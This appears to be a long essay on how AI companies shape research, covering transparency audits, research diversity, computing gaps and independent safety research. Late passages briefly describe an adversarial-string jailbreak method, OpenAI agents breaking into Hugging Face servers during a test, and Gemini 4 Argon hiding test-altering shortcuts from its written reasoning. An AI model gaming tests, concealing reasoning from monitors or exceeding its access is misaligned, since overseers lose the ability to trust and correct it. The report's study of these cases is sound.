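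Industry papers started to pull ahead on documentation in 2018, when industry's share of papers was near its peak, so a falling share can't explain how the lead began. More selective publishing could explain why it lasted. Companies may also have published more papers even as their share fell. The number of papers at the five conferences rose from 6,616 in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024, so companies published more in 2024 than in 2021 unless their share fell by almost half.

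The audits also leave out the most commercially important documents of these years because companies published them outside conferences. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, data or training, but this could not lower any conference's average because OpenAI published the report itself. Audits of conference papers also leave out cases where DeepSeek or Meta puts a model's weights on a website with a technical report.

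A better measure would be the share of a laboratory's research that it made public. Only the laboratory has that information, although an outside auditor could check its figures without revealing what the papers contain. Payroll studies, which track researchers who stop publishing, partly avoid this problem.

### Disclosure about deployed models

Selection is less of a problem if the questions are fixed in advance and a company scores nothing for those it doesn't answer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies this way on their main AI models, so a company can't raise its score by publishing hundreds of papers on subjects the questions don't cover. The index's questions cover 15 areas, including how the company obtained its training data, who can access the model and how the company monitors it after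 release.

The average score in the third edition, published in December 2025, was low, but scores varied widely among the 13 companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, describes three groups. The top group scored around 75 out of 100, the middle around 35 and the lowest around 15. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to recreate it, and the only one to give the data to outsiders such as auditors. xAI and Midjourney got 14 each and disclosed nothing about their data or the risks of their models. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about their environmental impact, such as energy use.

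The average fell from 58 in 2024 partly because the set of companies changed. xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek were new in 2025, and their scores averaged about 22. Without them the average would have been a little under 50, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The rewritten questions may explain some of the rest.

Changes in rank are harder to explain that way, because every company faced the same new questions. Among the six companies scored in all three editions of the index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up with professors among its founders, rose from second-last to first. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 in one year, partly because it published no technical report for Llama 4. Outsiders could download Llama 4's weights but knew little about how Meta had made the model.

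Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, and less on industry-wide incentives. The wide range of scores partly supports this, but companies in the same industry can have quite different incentives. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what data a model contains before they rely on it, and it has no leading chatbot whose secrets a rival would want. It probably has less to lose from openness than OpenAI does.

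The scores don't follow ownership in any obvious way. Mistral, a French company whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta, was still independent in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18, even further than Meta's. The index covers too few companies to test the effect of ownership properly, and it measures what companies disclose about their products, not how freely their researchers can publish. It also depends on companies telling the truth. A developer can earn credit for describing its safety tests, but outsiders often can't repeat them without access that only the developer can give.

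## Studies of what gets researched

Audits of papers and code can't detect changes in what researchers study. If a hundred researchers switched from medical imaging to chatbots and published everything they did, every measure of openness would stay the same. Agenda-setting is influence over which questions a field works on, and a company can have a great deal of it without forbidding any projects.

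### How companies influence a field's choices

Computing power probably matters most, because a group that can't train a large model has to choose questions it can study with a small one. Nur Ahmed, then at MIT, said in 2023 that many researchers "had abandoned certain research trajectories" because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete with industry, according to Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*.

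Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare their methods, can have a similar effect. A paper that beats the best previous score is easier to publish. If the best scores belong to models that took enormous computing power to train, a clever idea tested on a small model may look like a failure. In *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Eastwood quotes Ahmed's worry that younger researchers will follow industry's lead if its benchmarks become the standard. But academics set benchmarks too, including ImageNet.

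Miserocchi and colleagues found that a paper at a leading conference improves a student's chance of a job at a large technology company. Students who want such a job, including those who are never hired, therefore have a reason to choose topics those companies care about. Nobody seems to have measured how many students choose topics for this reason.

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023), a paper for a US National Bureau of Economic Research conference, describes how Joelle Pineau divided her time between McGill University and Facebook's laboratory. At McGill she tended to work on healthcare, with money from Google, Samsung and Huawei. Companies were therefore paying for university research on a subject that their own researchers seldom publish on.

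Free tools also make some research easier than the alternatives. Many academics build their neural networks with PyTorch, from Meta, or TensorFlow, from Google, and an idea that doesn't fit these programs takes longer to try. A released model can have the same effect. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) counted the papers at the NeurIPS conference that studied or used Google's language model BERT or its close relatives. They found 20 in 2019 and 65 in 2021, when these made up nearly 3% of the conference's papers. Google didn't have to ask anyone to study BERT, because it gave the model away and most academics could not have afforded to train their own.

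Some of this influence is accidental. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, note that graphics chips, which manufacturers developed for video games, happened to suit neural networks. Once neural networks worked well on these chips, the networks attracted investment, which paid for more data and better machines, and these improved the networks further. Other approaches could fall behind even if nobody had shown that they were worse.

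### Industry's share of people and models

The best-known figures on industry's dominance come from a 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models (by number of weights) in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Companies, alone or with universities, held the best score on 91% of the benchmarks the team followed from 2020 onwards.

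These figures are dated, and the PhD trend has since reversed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of new AI PhDs going to industry peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024. The number hired by companies rose slightly, from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain, but the figures cover only two years and a few hundred people. They also leave out professors who later move to companies, as some of the new academics may.

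Industry's dominance of model development has hardly changed. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, companies built 87 (91.6%) on their own and universities built one. Most of the others were joint projects. The difference from the 96% in the *Science* article doesn't show a decline, because that article counted only the largest models, whereas a model can be notable for its performance, citations or historical importance.

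Universities wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and companies wrote 11.5%. Stanford HAI reports that among each year's 100 most-cited papers, the number from industry alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies also contributed to other papers on the 2024 list. Google had authors on seven, some of them evidently joint work. The drop is consistent with companies withholding the papers that other people most wanted to read, but citations take years to accumulate, so the 2024 list could still change. A company can also influence academics through a model they all use, even without publishing a paper about it.

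### The gap in computing power

Besiroglu and colleagues identified which of 650 notable models were in the top quarter for computing power when released. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. The largest such model from an academic-led team was a protein model, trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory. It used less than 1% as much computing as industry's largest model.

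The gap was much smaller in ordinary research. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, teams with an industry author reported hardware that was on average five times as powerful as academic teams' hardware. Around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, so the other 70% were using machines that at least some universities also had. Much of what companies published in 2021 was therefore within reach of a rich university, though the largest models were not. (These figures compare the theoretical speed of the machines, and a company may also run them for longer.)

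Besiroglu's team also asked whether academics move away from subjects that become expensive. They counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications on the 25 largest topics in machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% increase in these terms was associated with a fall of about 1.7% in the share of papers by purely academic teams. The fall was larger in language research, at 2.8% for language modelling.

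That fall in share doesn't prove that any academic left. If academics write 90 of the 100 papers on a topic and companies then add 20 more, the academic share falls from 90% to 75%, though academics are writing as much as before. The share would also fall if professors stayed with the topic but started working with company co-authors. Ahmed's interviews suggest that some people did give up, but don't show how many.

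### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure the variety of AI research. They collected the 1.84 million papers on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and identified the ones about AI from their categories and vocabulary. They then used a program to group words that tended to appear together in the abstracts into topics. After removing topics made up of generic phrases, they had 557 topics and could describe any group of papers by each topic's share of it.

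They measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends on how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure ignores the shares and adds up how different the topics are from one another. The Rao-Stirling measure combines both ideas:

diversity = Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of two topics, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over every pair. Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper.

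In a hypothetical field with three topics, language and vision might be 0.2 apart, with symbolic logic 0.9 from both. If each topic has a third of the papers, the diversity is 0.22. If language and vision grow to 45% each and logic shrinks to 10%, diversity falls to 0.12. The Weitzman measure would be the same in both cases because all three topics still have papers.

The paper's main result is a long broadening followed by stagnation, despite the question about narrowing in its title. Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017 on the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, while the Weitzman measure mostly levelled off earlier. Only some versions of the analysis show a decline.

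Klinger and colleagues repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 AI papers that had a company author with samples of 1,000 that didn't, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse in topic by every measure the study used. They concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising, and making better use of graphics chips. Papers without a company author more often covered medical scans, healthcare, epidemics, law, ethics, and older techniques outside deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers).

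The difference is less certain for individual organisations. The team compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies were less diverse in eight of the nine basic versions of this test, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Google, Microsoft, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were all among the narrowest organisations. The estimates for single organisations are very imprecise, so their exact order means little. But if the most prestigious American universities really are about as narrow as Google, research is not necessarily more varied because it is done at a university.

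The method has other weaknesses. It identifies subjects by their vocabulary, so a paper with a new idea about language models looks much like any other paper on language models. It also leaves out work that companies never published. Klinger and colleagues expect that this work is more applied and that including it would make companies look even narrower, which is plausible but impossible to check. The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

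Research on a topic can also grow while diversity falls. Sixty percent of the AI papers in the collection appeared after 2018. If a topic went from 100 papers out of 1,000 to 300 out of 6,000, its share would halve but the number of papers on it would triple. A patient with a rare disease would care more about the amount of research on it than about its share of the field.

### Novel academics and highly cited companies

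A division of labour between companies and universities could be good for the field. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) classifies AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether their teams were purely academic, purely industrial or mixed.

Liang and colleagues found that, among papers from 2015, those by industry teams were about 74% more likely than academic ones to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. Industry teams also produced 25 of the leading language and vision models of 2022, while academic teams produced two. But academic papers were more novel, as judged by whether they cited unusual combinations of earlier work. In 2020, the typical academic paper scored 2.8 times as high on this measure as the typical industry paper. The differences in citations and novelty remained after Liang and colleagues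 controlled for subfield, team size, and how senior and well cited the team members were. Jurowetzki, Hain and their co-authors similarly found that researchers' work tended to become less novel after they moved to industry.

Mixed teams of academic and industry researchers behaved, on the whole, like industry teams, with many citations and less novelty. Their papers were more novel and less cited when the first and last authors were academics than when both came from industry. If this pattern is causal, a professor who joins a company's project may be contributing labour more than ideas.

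Liang and colleagues conclude that academic and industry research complement each other and would be hard to replace. That seems right for the years they studied, but their novelty score may partly measure subject matter. One of their examples of highly novel work applies a statistical method to chest X-rays. Such a paper scores well because it cites both medical and computing research, which few others do. Academics write more about medicine, so they would score higher even if their methods were no more original. The novel papers were also cited less, and the gap did not shrink with time, although in most sciences novel papers eventually attract more citations.

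### When a company helps basic science

Yue makes the strongest case for company involvement. At top AI conferences, papers with a company author averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for the rest. Most of that gap probably exists because companies hire people who were already successful. To remove this effect, Yue studied 3,965 researchers with dual affiliations and compared the papers each person wrote with a university team to those they wrote with a company team in the same year.

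In Yue's model, each researcher has several ideas, and each idea has a value for science and a value for the company. At a university the researcher picks the idea with the highest scientific value, *S*ᵤ. A company picks the idea that is worth most to itself, which has scientific value *S*ᶠ, but its data, engineers and computers multiply that value by *R*. The company produces the better science if:

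*R* × *S*ᶠ > *S*ᵤ

Suppose the best idea for science is worth 10 and the company's resources double the value of whatever idea it chooses. If the company chooses an idea worth 8 to science, the resulting paper is worth 16 and science gains. If it chooses one worth only 3, the paper is worth 6 and science loses.

Yue's example of a gain is Hinton's distillation paper. The subject suited both Google, which wanted models that were cheap to run, and Hinton, who was continuing earlier academic work. Google supplied the data and machines. The first conference to receive the paper rejected it, and it was never formally published. By May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations.

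Across all the researchers, papers with a company team received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the method of calculation, and were 54% more likely to reach the top 5% by citations. The benefit was greater at companies that published more research, as expected if resources are the cause.

Yue calls the main result a "conditional correlation" because researchers choose which ideas to take to which employer, and they may take their most promising ones to the company. Yue answers that they would do so only because the company could do more with those ideas, which would itself mean that its resources help. This is a good answer, but researchers might also do it to please the employer that pays them more, and people may notice a paper more when it comes from Google. The citations are also to papers published before 2018, when companies let researchers publish most of their work, and a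 company's resources can't benefit other scientists if it keeps the results secret.

The same comparison is the best evidence that companies influence what researchers study. When working with a company team, researchers were about 53% less likely to publish in medicine, 74% less likely in biochemistry and 10% less likely in physics, but more likely to publish in computer science and engineering. The comparison covers the same people in the same years, so a difference in who companies hire can't explain this.

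But it may only mean that researchers divide their projects between two jobs. In 2018, Pineau published with industry colleagues on reinforcement learning, and with McGill colleagues on cancer treatment in mice and on a smart wheelchair. If she would have done the same medical work without Facebook, her company job did not reduce her medical research. A loss is more likely when someone leaves the university completely and has no second team for such projects.

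### Did companies narrow the field, or did deep learning?

Companies and universities may have moved towards the same topics simply because deep learning worked. AlexNet came before any of the acquisitions, and its results in 2012 gave computer scientists good reason to switch to neural networks without encouragement from a company.

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to study who gained from the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, which it treats as unforeseeable. Large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences after 2012. Less prestigious universities fell behind, which Ahmed and Wahed attribute to a lack of computing power. In this account, the companies' larger role was mostly a result of deep learning's success, which favoured organisations that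 could afford the expensive machines it needed.

The timing also counts against companies as the original cause of narrowing. They bought DNNresearch and DeepMind and set up large laboratories between 2013 and 2016, when AI research was becoming more diverse. Diversity stopped rising only in about 2017, the year of the transformer. Companies might have needed several years to have an effect, but a method that suddenly worked for many problems could have produced the same result by itself. (The transformer did come from Google, so the two explanations aren't entirely separate.)

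The leading American universities study a narrow range of AI topics, perhaps because their researchers chose deep learning for its merits, or perhaps because they followed companies that gave them money, computers and jobs. A simple comparison between universities can't separate these explanations, because the universities with the closest ties to industry also have the best students and equipment.

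A better test would use cases where a company's influence changed for reasons unrelated to how promising a topic was. When a professor leaves for a company, for example, researchers could compare the topics that the remaining students work on with those that similar students elsewhere choose. Gofman and Jin used professors' departures to study start-ups, and researchers could use the same departures to study thesis topics. A change in a company's plans would also help, such as the one that led Google to move most of AlphaFold's original authors to other teams by the summer of 2026.

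So far, the success of deep learning looks like the main reason so many researchers work on the same topics. Companies probably strengthened the trend by making it expensive to compete and by giving away tools that favoured deep learning. They also seem to have moved their own researchers away from medicine and other subjects with no obvious place in their products. None of these studies separates the effects of acquisitions from those of hiring, so how much acquisitions contributed is unknown. An acquisition can also broaden research, as at DeepMind, where Google spent years funding work on Go and proteins that few investors would have supported.

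### Money for other research

Governments have tried to give academics more computing power and more freedom to choose what to research. Eastwood reports that in May 2023 the United States announced $140 million for seven new National AI Research Institutes. A larger plan, the National AI Research Resource, would give academics shared computers and data. In January 2023 an official task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to fund it. A year later the National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot, partly with computing that companies donated.

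Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in 2025 as part of a national scheme for AI researchers. In 2026 it committed £60 million to two university-led AI laboratories. The laboratory funding pays for people and projects as well as machines, because universities also need engineers who can run a large cluster.

Private donors have paid for open academic work too. In June 2025 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, pledged $100 million to the new Laude Institute, which supports computer science research. Its first large grant gives a laboratory at Berkeley $3 million a year for five years. That August the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, and several universities to build fully open models for scientists. Nvidia is supplying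 about half, and it benefits if more scientists do research that needs its chips.

These sums are small beside what companies spend. The *Science* article put industry's worldwide spending on AI in 2021 at more than $340 billion. That year, American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, about as much as Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. No public scheme is likely to close this gap. Ahmed and his co-authors ask instead for universities to have enough capacity to check companies' models and to build alternatives where the public needs them.

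How public computing is used may therefore matter more than how much there is. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend reserving it for work that companies neglect, such as models for tropical diseases or for languages with few speakers online; for risky ideas; and for research on understanding large models and making them safe. Allocating it by benchmark scores would probably send most of it to the universities that already resemble Google, for research that Google is already doing.

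## Evidence on the room for independent safety research

Safety research counts as independent if the researchers don't depend on the AI system's maker for pay, access or permission to publish. A researcher can have one of these freedoms without the others. A Berkeley professor, for example, can publish anything but can't see how Google trained Gemini. Google employees who know how it was trained may need the company's approval to write about it.

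### The people outside the companies

In 2026 The Atlantic found roughly more than 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. AI companies now recruit mathematicians, physicists and biologists as well as computer scientists, so the total is a poor guide to how many safety researchers universities have lost.

Few academics test large models for safety, so even a few departures matter. *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 paper with Bo Li of the University of Illinois and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford as senior authors, tested OpenAI's GPT models for bias, privacy leaks and other faults and won a prize at the NeurIPS conference. Both joined Meta in July 2026, according to 张's article *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which is based on reporting by The Information. They can no longer study Meta's models as outsiders, and Meta's rivals may not want Meta employees examining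 their models.

爱范儿 reports that Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind because she needed data, computing power and a budget to study the safety of the most advanced models. She leads DeepMind's safety and alignment organisation, which includes a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). But she kept her Berkeley safety laboratory, according to *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, Sumability's summary of a TechCrunch article.

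If Dragan could not have done this research at Berkeley, the public lost little of it when she moved to DeepMind, which gained an experienced safety researcher. The loss is in outside criticism, because although her Berkeley students may still publish whatever they like, it is awkward for them to write a damaging study of Gemini when the head of their laboratory also works for Google.

Companies also hire people from other fields for safety work. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Hiring him adds to safety research overall but not to independent safety research. Tiku also reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economists since May to study AI's effect on jobs, and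 that some observers worry that company backing could distort such work.

Most researchers who leave universities for companies don't seem to bring what they learn back. 爱范儿 cites a finding by Akcigit and colleagues that about 70% of those who left academia were still at companies five years later. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. He told The Information that he would find it very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

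Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what AI companies build. Government agencies and courts need people who understand the models and don't work for their makers. They can be useful even if they never train a large model.

### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety research from Anthropic, Google (including DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from a public database. They added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites because the database missed many of them.

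To find the safety papers, the team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half the papers. They then used a language model to pick out the papers that were about safety or reliability, leaving 1,178, and to assign each to one category, such as alignment, testing, or ethics and bias. The team divided the credit for joint papers by author, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

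On this basis, the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255. Safety research has continued under company ownership, making up about one in six of the companies' papers, compared with one in eight of the universities'. The companies' work was also cited far more, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each received more citations for safety research than any of the universities.

Strauss and colleagues are more worried about what the companies study. Company research on alignment and testing grew quickly, and most of it examined models before release. Research on what happens once millions of people use a model remained a low priority, and companies paid less attention to bias than before.

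The team also searched all the papers, not only those on safety, for words linked to eight risky uses or problems. The table gives the team's counts. The last column is a simple calculation of how many papers the companies would have produced on each subject if they had covered it at the same rate as the universities. The companies wrote 1,527 papers in total, and the universities wrote 3,578.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
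|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues accuse the companies of severely neglecting these subjects, which make up only 4% of company papers, but the universities' share was just 6%. Companies fell well behind in medicine, misinformation and finance, but wrote twice as much as expected about false statements and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. The two groups were about equal on persuasion and flattery, and neither published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

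Even these differences are uncertain, because the table includes any paper that contained the search terms. A paper on using a language model to sort hospital notes could be included without covering the risks. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones counted as safety research.

The categories are also imprecise. The language model classified several papers on flattery as alignment, which the study treats as pre-release work, although flattery mainly affects people using the finished product. The count omits the safety documents that companies publish with new models, and it can't include anything companies learned from their users but didn't share.

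The citation totals omit at least one very important paper, OpenAI's 2022 work on training language models to follow instructions. It had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI research in the study. Including it would have made the companies look even more influential. But the paper's method also made ChatGPT possible, so research that counts as alignment work may be just as valuable for building a product.

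Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of released products on commercial pressure and on a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. The second explanation is disputed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face's servers during a security test. Research before release clearly deals with real dangers too, and counting papers can't show how much of each kind of research is needed.

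The team also found that Google's output of public papers on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and that output fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington as well. Google's decline is consistent with it withholding more research, but the universities had no new policy of secrecy, so part of the fall may come from gaps in the database.

### Access to the models

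Outsiders have the most freedom with open-weight models. They can use one company's open model to find weaknesses in another's closed one. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University searched for strings of characters that would make a model comply with a harmful request. The search calculates how each change to the string affects the model's answer, which only someone with the weights can do directly.

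The team found the strings using open models and then tried them on closed ones. The strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. The team didn't need either company's permission to discover the weakness, although it warned them before publishing.

Studying even a much stronger open model, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, wouldn't tell outsiders how people use Meta's products. Strauss and colleagues list information that only the companies have, including users' conversations, safety incident reports, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test results.

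Outside researchers have to test closed models through the same interface as customers. *DecodingTrust* took this approach and found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 but easier to mislead with prompts designed to get round its rules, perhaps because it followed instructions more precisely. Such tests can reveal a fault but seldom its cause, and they can be hard to repeat if the company changes or withdraws the model. Strauss and colleagues point out that the version software developers use may also lack protections built into the public app, so results from one may not apply to the other.

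A company may also close a researcher's account, since testing its models for dangerous behaviour often breaks its terms of use. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and many co-authors proposed two remedies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension.

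These promises would make testing safer but wouldn't give researchers anything new to study. Strauss and colleagues want to combine legal protection with access to records of how people use AI products. Companies would give approved academics limited samples with private information removed, and show accredited auditors more under confidentiality agreements. Regulators could demand records by law. This access could fill the gap that the counts of published papers only suggest, but companies would have to hand over data that might be used to sue them.

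At present, outside researchers get the deepest access by invitation. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR published its findings in August 2026. The investigators could study the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, which no outsider could have seen without OpenAI's agreement. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published the results of testing two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

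A company that gives evaluators access can attach conditions. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to review and approve the report. METR explained that OpenAI had given it confidential information, and said it had not accepted this condition for any of its other published reports. Accepting such a condition may let an evaluator learn more, but the evaluator then can't promise readers that it was free to publish everything.

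More outsiders should soon have access to AI companies. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement implements a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against. The companies will presumably also pay the auditors. Financial auditors are paid by their clients too, but the law specifies much of what they must examine and report.

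### Permission to publish and to speak

The best-known dispute over permission to publish happened at Google in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and academics on the dangers of large language models. It covered their energy use, the prejudices in their training text, and people's tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

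Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored relevant work, including work on making models more efficient, and that the team had submitted it for review only a day before the deadline. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at such short notice.

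Google failed to suppress the paper, which came out in March 2021 and became one of the most famous in AI ethics. But in February Google had also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Reuters had reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and, in at least three cases, had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light.

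Google already used the language model BERT in its search engine, so the paper criticised a technology close to Google's main product. The dispute therefore fits the economic theory, although Google risked its reputation rather than a technical secret.

In 2026, another dispute at Google concerned where safety staff sit in the company. Google moved its responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter item based on a Wall Street Journal report.

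Staff told their managers that the move would make the team less independent and less able to see what the Gemini developers were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff feared the team would be worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its products.

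Two years earlier, Google had made the opposite argument when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible-AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It moved other responsibility teams to a central trust and safety group at about the same time, so it has never kept all of this work in one place. But if being close to the developers helped in 2024, the staff who expected to lose that closeness in 2026 had good reason to object.

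The team was never independent, since its members worked for Google before and after the move. The danger is that people whose job is to influence governments will now manage the people who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Nobody outside Google has shown that this has changed a test result or delayed a warning.

Employees may also want to talk about risks that never appear in a research paper. DeepMind staff who objected in November 2026 to the limits on their speech wanted to discuss the dangers of AI in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. A former DeepMind spokesperson has also described silence at the company about the risk of human extinction.

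That silence can't have been complete, because DeepMind's leaders have warned about extreme risks themselves. But a company can let its chief executive discuss extinction in general terms and still discourage staff from saying how the danger applies to its own plans. Some people speak out only after they leave, as Hinton did. In September 2026 a former DeepMind researcher warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it might be running out (Reuters, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*, 2026). Those who leave and speak may be more worried than those who stay, so we can't tell from their statements what most employees would say if they felt free to speak.

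News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports said they were suspected of giving sensitive material to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

A week later the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety and advisory committees. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

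OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

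Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and OpenAI invited METR to investigate but may not have agreed to show it everything. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared. Even if the dismissals were fair, other employees will probably tell METR less if they aren't sure what they may share, and its next investigation will be harder.

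In July 2025, Korbak and Balesni both worked outside the AI companies, Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation. That month they led a paper urging developers to preserve the ability to monitor AI models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. At OpenAI they could help put this advice into practice, but the company could also dismiss them.

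### What only a company can see

In October 2026 Google published an example of the problem researchers had warned about. While training Gemini 4 Argon, it had penalized the model for taking shortcuts, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The first figure alone would have suggested that the training was working. Google gave the episode as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

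A university could deliberately demonstrate the same effect with an open model, and OpenAI researchers had already done so with one of their own models in 2025. But only Google could discover that the effect had occurred by accident during the training of one of the world's most powerful models. An outside tester with access only to the finished model might have concluded that it rarely took shortcuts.

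The best argument for doing safety research inside companies is that their researchers can catch a fault during training, when the company can still fix it, and compare versions that outsiders never see. They can also persuade the people building the model to change their approach. Some of the best-known research on training AI to follow human preferences came from a 2017 collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google already owned.

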